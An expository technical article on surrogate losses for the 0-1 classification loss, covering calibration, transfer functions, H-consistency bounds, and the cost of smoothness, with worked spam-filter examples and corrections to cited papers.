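# Surrogate losses for the 0-1 classification loss, and when a smooth nonlinear combination of losses is the better surrogate

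## What is the 0-1 loss, and why is it replaced in training?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". The simplest way to judge a classifier is to count its mistakes. The 0-1 loss does this: it equals 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average is the error rate. Training almost always minimises a surrogate loss instead, a different function that numerical methods can handle, in the hope that a model with a low surrogate loss will also make few mistakes. The surrogate is usually a sum, with one term for each example and, if the model has several tasks, one for each task. This raises the questions of when that hope is justified and whether some nonlinear function of the individual losses would be a better surrogate than their sum.

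### Score, margin and risk

Most classifiers output a score before they output a label. With two labels, written +1 and −1, the score is a single real number and its sign gives the label. With more labels there is one score per class, and the largest wins. In the binary case the margin u is the true label times the score. It is positive when the prediction is right, and its size tells how far the score lies from flipping. The 0-1 loss is then 1 if u ≤ 0 and 0 if u > 0. (A margin of exactly zero has to count as something. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, the standard reference on surrogates, count it as an error.)

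Suppose a spam filter's only input is whether a message contains a link. Half of all messages do, and 80% of those are spam. Of the messages without a link, 30% are spam. Spam is labeled +1 and legitimate messages −1. The filter gives a score of 1.5 to messages with a link and 0.5 to the rest, so it classifies everything as spam. For messages with a link, the margin is 1.5 if the message is spam and −1.5 if it is legitimate. The filter's risk, or expected 0-1 loss, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45.

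A better rule labels a message spam only if it has a link. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, and no rule that uses only this feature can do better, because messages that look identical can have different labels. The rule that picks the likelier label at every input is the Bayes classifier, and its risk, here 0.25, is the Bayes risk. The first filter's excess risk is the difference between its risk and the Bayes risk, 0.20. All of it comes from the messages without links, which make up half the total and which the first filter mislabels with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3. In general, if η is the probability of the label +1 at some input, choosing the less likely label there raises the probability of error by |2η − 1|. The excess risk is the average of this increase over all inputs, counting zero wherever the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier.

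In practice these probabilities are unknown, so training minimises the average loss over a finite sample, called the empirical risk. How well a low empirical risk carries over to new examples is a separate problem, called generalisation, which arises for any loss.

### Two obstacles

Lowering the filter's score for messages without links from 0.5 to 0.4 changes no labels, so the risk stays at 0.45. The risk is the same at 0.3 and 0.01, then drops abruptly to 0.25 when the score crosses zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it affects the loss. With the 0-1 loss, a tiny change almost always has no effect, because the gradient "is zero almost everywhere" (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*).

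The 0-1 loss can be minimized without gradients, by search. A finite sample has only finitely many labelings, and a simple model can produce only some of them. For example, a linear classifier, or halfspace, divides the space with a flat boundary, so it can produce only 14 of the 16 possible labelings of four points in general position in the plane. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) proves that an optimum can be found by checking only boundaries that pass through D of the data points, where D is the number of features. Its algorithm does this in time that grows as N^(D+1) for N examples. With 150 examples and 3 features it takes at most 1.2 seconds, but each additional feature multiplies the bound by N, and with 150 examples and 20 features the bound is about 10^46. *Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2025) gives an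 exact method for two-layer networks with K hidden units, but its time grows as N^(DK+1), so exact solutions are limited to small datasets.

A better search algorithm is unlikely to remove this growth, because minimising the 0-1 loss is NP-hard even for linear classifiers when the number of features can grow. If an algorithm could always do it in polynomial time, then every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt.

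Settling for an approximate answer does not help much either. Early proofs showed that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 261/262 of the best achievable number of correct labels, and later proofs lowered that factor to 84/85 and then to just above 1/2. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) review these results and prove that even when a simple conjunction of yes/no features labels 99% of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels 51% correctly. Always predicting the more common label already gets at least 50% right.

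That theorem applies only to algorithms that must output a halfspace, so an algorithm that outputs a richer model might still succeed. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) largely rules this out. It assumes that certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard, an assumption familiar from cryptography, and shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee a classifier of any kind that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when the best halfspace is almost perfect.

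These are worst-case results. If some halfspace makes no errors, finding a good one is easy. The problem is also easier when the features follow a Gaussian distribution. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) notes that known algorithms then come within a constant factor of the best halfspace's error in polynomial time. Getting within a small additive amount α of that error takes many more examples, with the number growing as the number of features raised to a power of order 1/α². *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) shows, again under a cryptographic assumption, that the problem remains hard for Gaussian inputs even if the boundary must pass through the origin.

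The additive guarantee itself relies on a surrogate. The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the absolute error, then picks a threshold. If the true label is +1 and the polynomial's value is 0.4, a random threshold between −1 and 1 exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.3, which is half the absolute error of 0.6. So the error rate is at most half the surrogate loss, and *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) calls this factor of 2 crucial to the algorithm's optimality.

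### The standard surrogates

Five losses recur in the literature. All of them are margin losses, meaning that they depend on the margin u alone.

| Loss | Formula φ(u) | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 2 | Factor needed to bound the 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if u ≤ 0, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−u)) | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.443 |
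| Exponential | e^(−u) | 7.389 | 1 | 0.135 | 1 |
| Squared | (1 − u)² | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^u) | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 2 |

The last column follows from each surrogate's value at u = 0. Every loss in the table is non-negative, so it can only fail to bound the 0-1 loss where u ≤ 0, since the 0-1 loss is 1 there. Each surrogate falls as u rises to 0, so its smallest value on that side is φ(0), and dividing by φ(0) raises that value to 1. Hardt and Recht, among others, write the squared loss with a factor of 1/2, and that version needs a factor of 2. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change which model minimises it, so scaling matters only for the bound.

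Support vector machines use the hinge loss, logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, uses the exponential loss. All the surrogates in the table except the sigmoid are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. If the score is linear in the parameters, the average of a convex margin loss is also convex in the parameters, so every point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. This guarantee does not carry over to deep networks, whose scores are not linear in the parameters, but the gradient still responds to small changes. Bartlett and colleagues also give a statistical reason for using surrogates. For some very rich classes of models, minimising a well-behaved surrogate on a sample still gives a guarantee on the risk, which minimising the 0-1 loss on the same sample would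 not.

The average hinge loss is an upper bound on the error rate, so if it is 0.1, the error rate is at most 0.1. But reducing the hinge loss can still increase the error rate. Suppose two examples have margins −3 and 0.5. Their hinge losses sum to 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, and one prediction is wrong. If the margins change to −1 and −0.2, the sum falls to 2 + 1.2 = 3.2, but both predictions are wrong. The inequality alone therefore does not guarantee a solution that decreases the classification error, although *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes it to do so.

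Outliers cause this trade in real training runs because a convex loss keeps growing as a point lies further on the wrong side. Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, built a dataset of 300 points, a tenth of them outliers. The best linear boundary makes 39 errors on it, but least squares, logistic regression and the support vector machine each made at least 61. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1 (or 2 after scaling), so a distant outlier cannot dominate the total loss. Hasan and Pal (2015), in *A New Smooth Approximation to the Zero One Loss with a Probabilistic Interpretation*, reproduce Nguyen and Sanner's counts on four standard datasets, where logistic regression made 323 training errors in total and a method that minimises a sigmoid loss made 285.

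Making the sigmoid closer to the 0-1 loss also makes it harder to optimise. Nguyen and Sanner replace u by Ku, and as K grows the sigmoid approaches the 0-1 loss at every margin other than zero, but their objective acquires more local minima. The gradient also becomes nearly flat again. At u = −2, the slope has magnitude 0.105 for K = 1 and about 0.00000002 for K = 10. To address these problems, they start at K = 2 and increase K in stages to 200. Each stage starts from the previous solution and searches nearby points to escape local minima.

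### Sums, and four places to depart from them

To train on a whole sample, practitioners usually add up the surrogate losses over its examples. When a model has several tasks, each with its own labels and loss, they also add the losses over tasks, with equal or fixed weights. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) describes this weighted sum, called linear scalarisation, as the most popular approach in practice, but says it can leave some tasks under-optimised. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library with 21 multi-task methods, groups such methods into those that combine the task losses into one objective, typically by weighting, and those that alter the tasks' gradients.

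The plain sum of losses cannot reach trade-offs between tasks on the non-convex part of the Pareto front (the set of outcomes where no task can improve without another getting worse). Even so, *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which the plain sum matched or beat more elaborate methods. A nonlinear combination therefore needs to do better than the plain sum to be worth using.

Write ℓ(i,t) for the surrogate loss on task t of example i. The usual objective is the sum of ℓ(i,t) over all i and t. Applying an increasing function to that grand total, a logarithm for instance, changes nothing about which model is best. A nonlinearity has to act on something smaller than the total, or take the losses separately, and there are four places for it:

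- **On one prediction's loss.** The objective is the sum of g(ℓ(i,t)) for some nonlinear g. With g(ℓ) = 1 − e^(−ℓ), the logistic loss becomes 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−u)) = 1/(1 + e^u), which is the sigmoid loss.
- **Across the classes or tasks of one example.** A function G combines ℓ(i,1), ℓ(i,2) and so on, and the results are then summed over examples. G might be a smooth maximum, a differentiable approximation to the largest of several numbers.
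- **Across all examples in a sample.** One function takes every example's loss together. *The Coherent Loss Function for Classification* (2014) constructs a convex bound of this kind that is strictly tighter than any sum of convex surrogates.
- **Across task averages.** Training first averages each task's loss over the sample, then combines the averages nonlinearly. If it adds their logarithms, halving a loss of 0.02 counts for as much as halving a loss of 2.

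Where the losses are combined matters as much as which function combines them. Suppose there are two examples and two tasks, and each task has a loss of 1 on one example and 0 on the other. Both task averages are 1/2, so the maximum over the task averages is 1/2 regardless of which examples have the losses of 1. Taking the maximum within each example and then averaging gives 1/2 if both losses of 1 are on the same example, and 1 if they are on different ones. Only the maximum within each example tracks the joint 0-1 loss, which equals 1 on an example if any of its tasks is wrong.

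### Tightness, calibration and ease of optimisation

*Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) states that a surrogate should make the optimisation problem easier while still encoding the original task. If the surrogate is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, how closely it follows that loss also matters. These properties are easy to confuse, and improving one can damage another.

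One bound is tighter than another if it is never larger and is smaller for at least one value of u. The hinge loss is tighter than the exponential loss, since 1 − u never exceeds e^(−u). Many pairs of losses can't be ordered this way. For example, the scaled sigmoid loss is below the scaled logistic loss at u = −2 (1.76 against 3.07) but above it at u = 2 (0.24 against 0.18).

A surrogate that bounds the 0-1 loss more tightly can be harder to optimise. For example, capping the hinge loss at 1 gives a tighter upper bound, but the capped loss is constant for all negative margins, so misclassified examples contribute nothing to the gradient.

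A surrogate is calibrated if minimising its expected value at each input yields the label that minimises the 0-1 loss there. (This differs from the other sense of calibration, in which stated probabilities match observed frequencies.) *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) frames the underlying question as what minimising the surrogate guarantees about the target loss. A surrogate can be convex and bound the 0-1 loss from above without being calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2u) for u ≤ 0 and e^(−u) for u > 0, which is strictly convex, decreases everywhere, and bounds the 0-1 loss without any scaling. But at an input where the label +1 has probability 0.4, its expected value is smallest at a score of exactly zero, which favours neither label, although −1 is the better answer. The sigmoid loss, by contrast, is calibrated but not convex.

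## When does minimising a surrogate also minimise the 0-1 loss?

Calibration is a condition on one input at a time. Fix an input where the label +1 has probability η, and let the model give it any score s. The margin is s if the label turns out to be +1 and −s if it turns out to be −1, so the expected surrogate loss at that input, called the conditional surrogate risk, is

C(s) = ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s).

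Bartlett and colleagues define H(η) as the lowest value that C can approach over all scores, and H⁻(η) as the lowest value it can approach over scores that are zero or have the sign of the less likely label. The surrogate is calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η except 1/2, where both labels are equally good predictions.

For the hinge loss at η = 0.7, the conditional risk for scores between −1 and 1 is C(s) = 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3(1 + s) = 1 − 0.4s, which is smallest at s = 1, with value 0.6. Among scores of zero or less, the smallest value is 1, at s = 0, so the best wrong-signed score is worse than the best score by 0.4. The definition uses lowest approachable values because a best score may not exist. With the sigmoid loss at η = 0.7, for example, the conditional risk falls towards 0.3 as s grows but never reaches it. Wrong-signed scores still have a conditional risk of at least 0.5, and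 the loss is calibrated.

Every calibrated margin loss φ can be multiplied by some constant to give an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. If no constant worked, φ would come arbitrarily close to 0 at margins of zero or less. At an input whose label is always +1, a score with the wrong sign could then give a loss as low as one with the right sign, so φ would not be calibrated. A loss that bounds the 0-1 loss from above need not be calibrated, and the strictly convex loss in the previous section is a counterexample.

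### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex margin loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0.

To prove one direction, suppose φ′(0) exists and is negative, and take η > 1/2 (the case η < 1/2 is symmetric). The slope of C at zero is ηφ′(0) − (1 − η)φ′(0) = (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative. C is therefore below C(0) = φ(0) at small positive scores, so H(η) < φ(0). Since C is convex, its graph never goes below its tangent at zero, and that tangent is above φ(0) to the left of zero. C is therefore at least φ(0) at every wrong-signed score, so H⁻(η) = φ(0) > H(η).

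The strictly convex loss that failed, e^(−2u) for u ≤ 0 and e^(−u) for u > 0, illustrates the other direction. Its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. Raising the score from zero changes C at the rate −η + 2(1 − η) = 2 − 3η, so it lowers C only if η > 2/3. By symmetry, lowering the score helps only if η < 1/3. For η between 1/3 and 2/3, the best score is zero. Any kink at zero produces such an interval around η = 1/2, but kinks elsewhere, such as the hinge loss's at u = 1, don't prevent calibration. The hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses have slopes at zero of −1, −1/2, −1 and −2, so all four are calibrated.

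*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2018) extends the test to mistakes with unequal costs. If losing a legitimate message is four times as bad as letting spam through, the best filter calls a message spam only when η > 0.8. For a convex surrogate, the slope of the conditional risk at score zero must then change sign at η = 0.8. This can be achieved by multiplying the loss on legitimate messages by 4, by replacing φ(−s) with φ(−4s) for those messages, or by combining a weight and a stretch whose product is 4.

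### From excess surrogate risk to excess error

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so the useful question is how much error a nearly minimal surrogate risk still allows. Let t = |2η − 1|, the extra probability of error from choosing the less likely label. For a calibrated convex loss the cheapest way to make that choice is a score of zero, which costs φ(0). Its excess over the minimum is the transfer function

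ψ(t) = φ(0) − H((1 + t)/2).

To calculate it, set η = (1 + t)/2 and minimise C:

- **Hinge.** Between −1 and 1, C(s) = 1 − ts, and C does not fall any further outside that range. The minimum is 1 − t at s = 1, so ψ(t) = t.
- **Squared.** C(s) = 1 − 2ts + s² = (s − t)² + 1 − t². The minimum is 1 − t² at s = t, so ψ(t) = t².
- **Exponential.** Setting the derivative of ηe^(−s) + (1 − η)e^s to zero gives s = ½ ln(η/(1 − η)). The minimum is 2√(η(1 − η)) = √(1 − t²), so ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²).
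- **Logistic.** The derivative of C is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) − η, so the best score is s = ln(η/(1 − η)). Substituting it gives the entropy −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η), and ψ(t) = ln 2 minus that entropy, or ½[(1 + t) ln(1 + t) + (1 − t) ln(1 − t)].

At η = 0.7, where t = 0.4, the values are:

| Loss | Best score | Lowest C | φ(0) | ψ(0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Squared | 0.4 | 0.840 | 1 | 0.16 |
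| Exponential | 0.424 | 0.917 | 1 | 0.083 |
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.082 |

The sigmoid loss is not convex, but the same calculation works and gives H(η) = min(η, 1 − η) and H⁻(η) = 1/2, so ψ(t) = t/2. For some other losses, the difference H⁻ − H is not a convex function of t, and ψ is then the largest convex function that never exceeds it.

Convexity of ψ matters in the step from one input to a whole distribution. Excess error is the average of t, counted as zero wherever the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier. Where the two disagree, the classifier's excess surrogate loss is at least ψ(t), and elsewhere it is at least zero. The excess surrogate risk is therefore at least the average of ψ over the same quantities. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

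ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that no larger function could replace ψ, because for every t there is a distribution and a classifier with excess error exactly t and excess surrogate risk as close to ψ(t) as desired. They show that a surrogate is calibrated if and only if, for every distribution, any sequence of models whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum has an error rate that approaches the Bayes risk.

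For the hinge loss the inequality reads: excess error ≤ excess hinge risk. For the logistic loss, ψ has derivative ½ ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)), which is at least t. Integrating from zero gives ψ(t) ≥ t²/2, and hence

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

The exponential loss obeys the same bound, because √(1 − t²) ≤ 1 − t²/2, and the squared loss obeys it without the 2.

The spam filter from the previous section makes a test case. It gave a score of 1.5 to messages with a link (η = 0.8) and 0.5 to the rest (η = 0.3), and its excess error was 0.20. Averaging C(s) − H(η) over the two kinds of message and inverting ψ gives:

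| Loss | Excess surrogate risk | Resulting bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Sigmoid | 0.179 | 0.358 |
| Logistic | 0.107 | 0.454 |
| Exponential | 0.347 | 0.758 |
| Squared | 0.810 | 0.900 |

All the bounds hold, but none is close. The squared loss gives the loosest bound because it penalises the score of 1.5 for exceeding the optimal score of 0.6, even though 1.5 gives the right decision.

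Excess surrogate risks are not comparable between losses. To guarantee at most one percentage point of excess error, the excess risk must be no more than 0.01 for the hinge loss but about 0.00005 for the logistic loss. The logistic figure is smaller because the bound on excess error scales with the square root of the excess logistic risk. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) establishes that this square-root scaling is typical of smooth losses. The hinge loss is not necessarily the better choice, since the same training effort may leave quite different excess risks for the two losses.

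The square root is also a worst case, caused by inputs where η is close to 1/2. If t is at least 0.4 everywhere, then t ≤ (0.4/ψ(0.4)) ψ(t), because ψ(t)/t never decreases as t grows. For the logistic loss, the factor 0.4/ψ(0.4) is 4.86, so an excess logistic risk of 0.001 limits the excess error to 0.0049, compared with 0.045 under the general bound. Bartlett and colleagues prove intermediate bounds for distributions in which η is rarely close to 1/2.

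### Restricted sets of models

All of this assumes that a model can set the score at each input independently, which real models cannot do. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) point out in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* that the classical consistency results assume a set of classifiers rich enough for the task.

A small example shows how high the error rate can be without that assumption. Suppose 80% of examples have the feature value x = 1 and the label +1, and the other 20% have x = 10 and the label −1. The models are s = wx, with no intercept. Any positive w misclassifies 20% of the examples, and any negative w misclassifies 80%. At w = 0, the slope of the average surrogate loss is φ′(0) × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10) = −1.2φ′(0), which is positive for every calibrated convex loss. The average is convex in w, so its minimum lies at a negative w. Minimising any calibrated convex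 margin loss therefore gives an error rate of 80%, although any positive w would give 20%. The average hinge loss, for instance, reaches its minimum of 0.88 at w = −0.1.

In 2022 Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced bounds that take the set of models into account, and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong's dissertation, builds on that work. An H-consistency bound limits how far a model's error exceeds the lowest error in its set H, in terms of how far its surrogate risk exceeds the lowest surrogate risk in H. (This H is a set of models and has nothing to do with the function H(η).) The bounds contain a correction called the minimizability gap. For a given loss, it is the lowest risk that any single model in H achieves, minus the average risk that would result from picking the best model in H afresh at every input. The gap is zero if H contains all functions. Writing R for the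 error rate, S for the surrogate risk, a star for the lowest value in H and M for the gaps, the bound for a model h is

ψ(R(h) − R\* + M_R) ≤ S(h) − S\* + M_S.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, call a set of models complete if its models can produce any real score at any input. For complete sets and calibrated convex losses, ψ is the transfer function already calculated. Limiting the scores can shrink ψ. For example, if scores must lie in [−½, ½], the lowest conditional hinge risk is 1 − t/2, so ψ(t) = t/2 and the bound doubles.

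In the example above, some w classifies x = 1 correctly with zero hinge loss, and a different w does the same for x = 10. The gaps are therefore 0.2 for the 0-1 loss and 0.88 for the hinge loss. For w = −0.1 the bound becomes 0.8 ≤ 0.88, which is correct and almost tight but does not guarantee that the model is near the best in its set. Training cannot shrink the gap, which depends only on the loss, the distribution and the set of models. The dissertation says that one cannot hope to estimate it.

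H-consistency bounds are most useful when the model set H is limited but the minimizability gap is small. The approximation error, which is the lowest risk in H minus the lowest risk of any function, is the usual measure of how limited H is. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) notes that a surrogate's minimizability gap never exceeds its approximation error and can be strictly smaller. Suppose each input has only one possible label, all scores in H lie between −2 and 2, and one model in H gives every input a score of 2 or −2, whichever has the correct sign. Its exponential loss is e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 at every input. Unrestricted functions can bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the approximation error is 0.135, and the classical bound allows this perfect classifier an excess error of up to 0.50. But no model in H has a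 lower loss at any input, so the minimizability gap is zero and the H-consistency bound correctly gives an excess error of zero.

Calibration is not strictly necessary on a restricted set, either. The dissertation cites experiments by Long and Servedio (2013) in which losses consistent only within the given set of models performed significantly better than a loss consistent over all functions.

### Is one convex surrogate best for every distribution?

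With unrestricted models, minimising any calibrated loss gives the Bayes classifier, which minimises the expected 0-1 loss. In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2018) therefore judge a surrogate by the error rate of the model that minimises it within a restricted set. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability η minimises its expected value. They conjecture that no convex proper loss gives the lowest error rate for every distribution and every set of models.

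Their numerical illustration contains a mistake. It compares two losses that treat the labels asymmetrically, with the input x uniform on [0, 1] and models that predict αx as the probability of the label +1. When the true probability is x², the paper gives error rates of 0.358 and 0.303 for the two losses. When it is 1/3 + x/3, the paper gives 0.417 and 0.421, so the ranking reverses. These figures can be reproduced only if the decision changes at x = α/2, but αx reaches 1/2 at x = 1/(2α). With the correct threshold, the error rates are 0.198 and 0.208 for the first distribution and 0.417 and 0.423 for the second, so the first loss has the lower error rate both times. The general point still holds because the two losses are mirror images, so swapping the labels and replacing αx by 1 − αx swaps their results.

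The hinge and logistic losses also change places. Here are two small samples, each with two models to choose from:

| Sample | Model | Margins | Errors | Total hinge loss | Total logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.958 |
| 1 | B | 4, −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.763 |
| 2 | C | 0.1, 0.1, 4 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.307 |
| 2 | D | 1, 1, −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.371 |

On sample 1, minimising the hinge loss selects the model without errors, but minimising the logistic loss selects B, because the logistic loss keeps falling beyond a margin of 1 and B's margin of 4 outweighs its mistake. On sample 2, only minimising the logistic loss selects the model without errors, because the hinge loss is 0.9 for each correct prediction with a margin of 0.1.

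Two models are enough to prove the conjecture as Reid and Williamson state it, because the conjecture does not fix the set of models. The proof compares any convex proper loss with a second one that is not a rescaled or shifted copy of it. Both vary continuously with the predicted probability, whereas the 0-1 loss jumps at 1/2, so none of the three is a weighted sum of the other two, even with a constant added for each label. By linear algebra, for any choice of signs, some finite distribution and pair of models give the three differences in average loss those signs. One model can therefore have the lower average for the first loss while the other has the lower average for the second loss and the lower error rate.

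So no convex proper surrogate is best in every case, but the proof relies on models built for the purpose. The result may not hold for a fixed, natural set of models. Ben-David and colleagues (2012), whom the dissertation cites, argued that the hinge loss is optimal among convex losses for margin-based error guarantees with linear predictors.

### The best factor between two losses

The bounds so far compare excess risks, whereas a multiplicative guarantee compares the losses themselves. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (November 2026) determines the best possible factor for any pair of losses with finitely many labels and decisions. One loss is a β-surrogate for another if some rule, possibly randomised, turns scores into decisions so that the surrogate loss is at least β times the expected target loss for every score and label. The largest such β is the smallest ratio, over all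 label probabilities, of the surrogate's lowest achievable expected loss to the target's. In the binary case, these lowest values are H(η) for the surrogate and min(η, 1 − η) for the 0-1 loss.

For a convex margin loss φ, the ratio H(η)/η is smallest at η = 1/2. H is a minimum of functions that are linear in η, so it is concave, and H(η)/η cannot rise as η goes from 0 to 1/2. Convexity of φ gives H(1/2) = φ(0), so β = 2φ(0). This is 2 for the hinge, squared and exponential losses and 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 for the logistic loss.

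A simple random rule achieves this factor. At a positive score s, it predicts −1 with probability φ(s)/(2φ(0)), capped at 1, and +1 otherwise; at negative scores, it does the reverse. If the true label is +1, the chance of error is at most φ(s)/(2φ(0)). If the true label is −1, the chance of error is at most φ(−s)/(2φ(0)), because φ(s) + φ(−s) ≥ 2φ(0) for any convex φ. For example, an average logistic loss of 0.1 guarantees an expected error rate of at most 0.072 under the random rule, compared with 0.144 when predicting the sign of the score.

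The factor can shrink as the number of classes grows. The multiclass hinge loss of Crammer and Singer penalises an example unless the correct class outscores every other class by at least 1. Its factor for k classes is k/(k − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows.

The multiplicative factor does not determine whether a loss is calibrated. The uncalibrated loss with a kink at zero has φ(0) = 1, so its factor is 2, the same as the hinge loss's. The factor is also less informative when labels are noisy. At η = 0.7, the lowest hinge loss is 0.6, which gives a bound equal to the Bayes error of 0.3, but the lowest logistic loss is 0.611, which gives a looser bound of 0.441.

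## What does smoothness cost, and can the cost be avoided?

Smooth losses are easier to minimise than losses with kinks. After T steps of gradient descent on a smooth convex loss, the average loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times 1/T, and accelerated versions improve this to 1/T². The hinge loss has a kink at u = 1, and subgradient methods, which can handle kinks, guarantee only 1/√T. *Linear-Core Surrogates*, by Mohri and Zhong, gives these rates as a reason to want a smooth loss. However, the logistic, exponential and squared losses, which are smooth, give a weaker guarantee on the 0-1 loss than the hinge loss does. Their bound on the excess 0-1 loss grows with the square root of the excess surrogate loss, while the bound for the hinge loss is linear.

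### Where the square root comes from

Take an input where η = (1 + t)/2, so that choosing the wrong label raises the probability of error by t. If φ has a second derivative at zero, then φ(s) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0)s + ½φ″(0)s² for small s. Substituting this into the conditional risk gives

C(s) ≈ φ(0) + tφ′(0)s + ½φ″(0)s².

The two labels are almost equally likely, so their linear terms nearly cancel and leave a slope of only tφ′(0). The quadratic terms have the same sign and do not cancel. The minimum is at s = −tφ′(0)/φ″(0), and since the cheapest wrong-signed score costs φ(0), the transfer function is

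ψ(t) ≈ t²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)).

For the logistic loss, φ′(0) = −1/2 and φ″(0) = 1/4, so ψ(t) ≈ t²/2. At t = 0.1, the approximation is 0.005 and the exact value is 0.005008. The formula also gives t²/2 for the exponential loss and t² for the squared loss, and it is exact for the squared loss.

With a curved loss, the conditional risk starts to fall at a rate proportional to t, and curvature stops the fall after a distance also proportional to t, so the total drop is proportional to t². The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so its conditional risk keeps falling at rate t until the score reaches the kink at 1, and the total drop is t. Stretching a curved loss by replacing φ(u) with φ(ku) does not help, because it multiplies both φ′(0)² and φ″(0) by k² and leaves their ratio unchanged.

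*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* proves this. If φ is convex and has a continuous second derivative, with φ′(0) < 0 and φ″(0) > 0, then for small t the transfer function lies between two positive multiples of t². The proof writes ψ(t) as the integral of s·C″(s) from zero to the best score, then bounds C″ by its smallest and largest values near zero. The paper proves the same rate for a family of multi-class losses that includes cross-entropy. According to the paper, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) had already shown that losses with this kind of curvature cannot do better than a square-root bound, and that calibrated convex losses made of straight pieces have linear transfer.

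### Rounding the hinge loss

One obvious compromise is to smooth the hinge loss slightly. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, studied the loss

φ(u) = (1/γ) ln(1 + e^(γ(1 − u))),

which approaches the hinge loss as γ grows. Its second derivative never exceeds γ/4, so a small γ means a smoother loss. After k steps of an accelerated method, their bound on the optimisation error is proportional to γ/(k + 2)². They conclude that smoothing helps optimisation but worsens the transfer to the 0-1 loss.

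The curvature formula shows by how much. Here φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0)) works out to e^γ/(2γ), so ψ(t) ≈ e^γt²/(2γ) when t is very small. For larger t, minimising C(s) exactly gives:

| Loss | Largest second derivative | ψ(0.1) | ψ(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| γ = 5 | 1.25 | 0.049 | 0.0013 |
| γ = 10 | 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.0051 |
| Hinge | none (kink) | 0.100 | 0.0100 |

With γ = 1, reducing t by a factor of 10 reduces ψ by a factor of about 100, as the square-root rate implies. With γ = 10, ψ is still half the hinge value at t = 0.01, and it behaves quadratically only when t is below about 2γe^(−γ) ≈ 0.0009. That threshold shrinks exponentially in γ, while the largest second derivative grows only linearly. A moderate amount of smoothing therefore reduces ψ only slightly, except at inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely.

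The paper's formula for the transfer is wrong. It gives an upper bound on the excess error of E + E ln(1/E)/(1 + γE), where E is the excess surrogate risk. Suppose γ = 1 and there is a single input with t = 0.000858. A score barely on the wrong side of zero then has an excess surrogate risk of 0.000001, so the bound is 0.000015, but the actual excess error is 0.000858. The proof treats a sufficient condition for an inequality as a necessary one. Mahdavi and colleagues also use this formula to argue that a well-chosen γ can make the excess error shrink faster than 1/√n with n training examples, so that argument needs a new proof.

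The square root is a bigger problem for data than for computation. After T steps, an accelerated method on the logistic loss leaves an excess surrogate risk of order 1/T². This bounds the excess error by order 1/T, which is better than the 1/√T from subgradient steps on the hinge loss. But extra steps cannot make up for a small sample. On noisy problems, the usual guarantees bound the excess surrogate risk by order 1/√n for n examples. Halving the resulting bound on the excess error takes 4 times as many examples with linear transfer, but 16 times as many with a square root, because the bound is then of order n^(−1/4).

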